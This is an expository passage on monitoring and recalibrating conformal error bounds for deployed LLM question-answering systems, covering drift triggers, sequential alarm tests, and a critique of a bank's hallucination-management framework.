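Doula and Mühlhäuser restored the target in nearly all cases by calibrating under all 12 settings and using the most cautious threshold, but this made the sets larger. The company with its own model can do the same or keep its settings fixed. A customer of a proprietary model can't see the numerical precision and may not learn that it has changed.

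### Monitoring and recalibration

*Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) lists several things that can drift after launch, including users' prompts, the model, the retrieval system, the tools and the policy on refusals. Besides logging versions, a team should agree on its responses in advance:

| Trigger | Response |
|---|---|
| Planned change of model, prompt, scorer or documents | Calibrate the new version before switching traffic |
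| Unusual jump in the answer rate or in empty answers | Label a fresh sample |
| Too many errors in the labelled sample | Send answers to people until recalibration is complete |
| New kind of question becomes common | Label it and calibrate it separately |
| Change in the law or company policy | Update the rules and sources, then rerun the test cases |

An operator can track the answer rate without labels. With 1,000 independent questions a day and a usual answer rate of 70%, chance alone would move the daily rate by more than 4.5 points on fewer than one day a year. A rise matters as much as a fall because it can mean that more errors are getting through. Li describes an extreme case in which classifiers were calibrated on one set of network traffic and run on another. The answer sets missed the right label every time, even though one classifier's top choice was still right 78% of the time.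 Between 96% and 100% of the sets were empty, which an operator could have seen without labels.

Other failures show up only in a labelled sample. If a team checks such a sample every week using a test with a 4% false-alarm rate, it has an 88% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. A sequential test avoids this problem. For example, a team that tolerates a 5% error rate and wants to notice a 10% rate starts a counter at 1. It doubles the counter for each wrong answer in a random sample, multiplies it by 0.90/0.95 for each right one, and raises an alarm if the counter reaches 20. If the error rate stays at or below 5%, the chance of ever raising an alarm is at most 1 in 20, however often the team looks. If the rate rises to 10%, the alarm takes roughly 160 labelled answers on average.

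Monitors that track scores instead of labels often assume exchangeability too. In *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, Han and Qu (2026) ran one on five real forecasting streams, where successive values depend on one another, and it kept raising alarms. On synthetic data that met the assumption, it raised an alarm in at most 1 of 60 runs. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) describes its false-alarm rate as nominal, not guaranteed, because the proof doesn't cover repeated use of one reference set. Teams should test such a monitor on past traffic before relying on it.

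An alarm doesn't make the bound valid again. *ConformalGuard* (2026) recommends that after updating the scorer, a team freeze it, collect and score fresh calibration cases, and recompute the threshold before deployment. If only the scorer has changed, the team can reuse old labels, provided that they weren't used to build the new scorer and the labeled cases still resemble live traffic. A new model gives new answers, which people have to label. At 4.5 minutes each, labeling 1,000 answers takes 75 hours, and a team that follows each flagship release should budget for this several times a year.

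### How a bank's framework differs

Pesaranghader and Li published an operational framework for the bank CIBC in January 2026. It cycles through detection, mitigation, validation and refinement, and sorts likely causes of hallucination into the model, the context and the data. If a model confidently states an outdated interest rate, for example, the fix is retrieval rather than retraining. The same sorting would help a team find what changed after an alarm.

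The framework starts from the probable cause of an error, while the questions above start from its consequences. It has no rule for when an answer justifies a reviewer's time, no bound on released errors, and no fixed trigger for recalibration. Its refinement stage keeps updating the model's calibration parameters, and each update would require recalibrating any conformal threshold the system uses.

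Its validation stage checks a repaired answer with the same measures that flagged the original. A repaired answer can pass those measures and still be false, so a team should also have people label a random sample of repaired answers.

Customers of current flagship models cannot use several of the tools that Pesaranghader and Li describe. They suggest lowering the temperature to keep answers factual, but GPT-6 Astra does not accept a custom temperature. Other suggestions, such as running a model many times with parts of its network switched off, require the weights. Their recommendation to score a proprietary model's text with an open-weight model is still practical.

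Their case study covers extracting data from loan applications and contracts. It lists fewer hallucinations and better accuracy among the benefits but reports no measurements, so it doesn't show how much the framework helps. For that task, a bank could first check that each extracted name, date and amount appears verbatim in the document, then calibrate a threshold for the fields where a value appears but may belong to something else.
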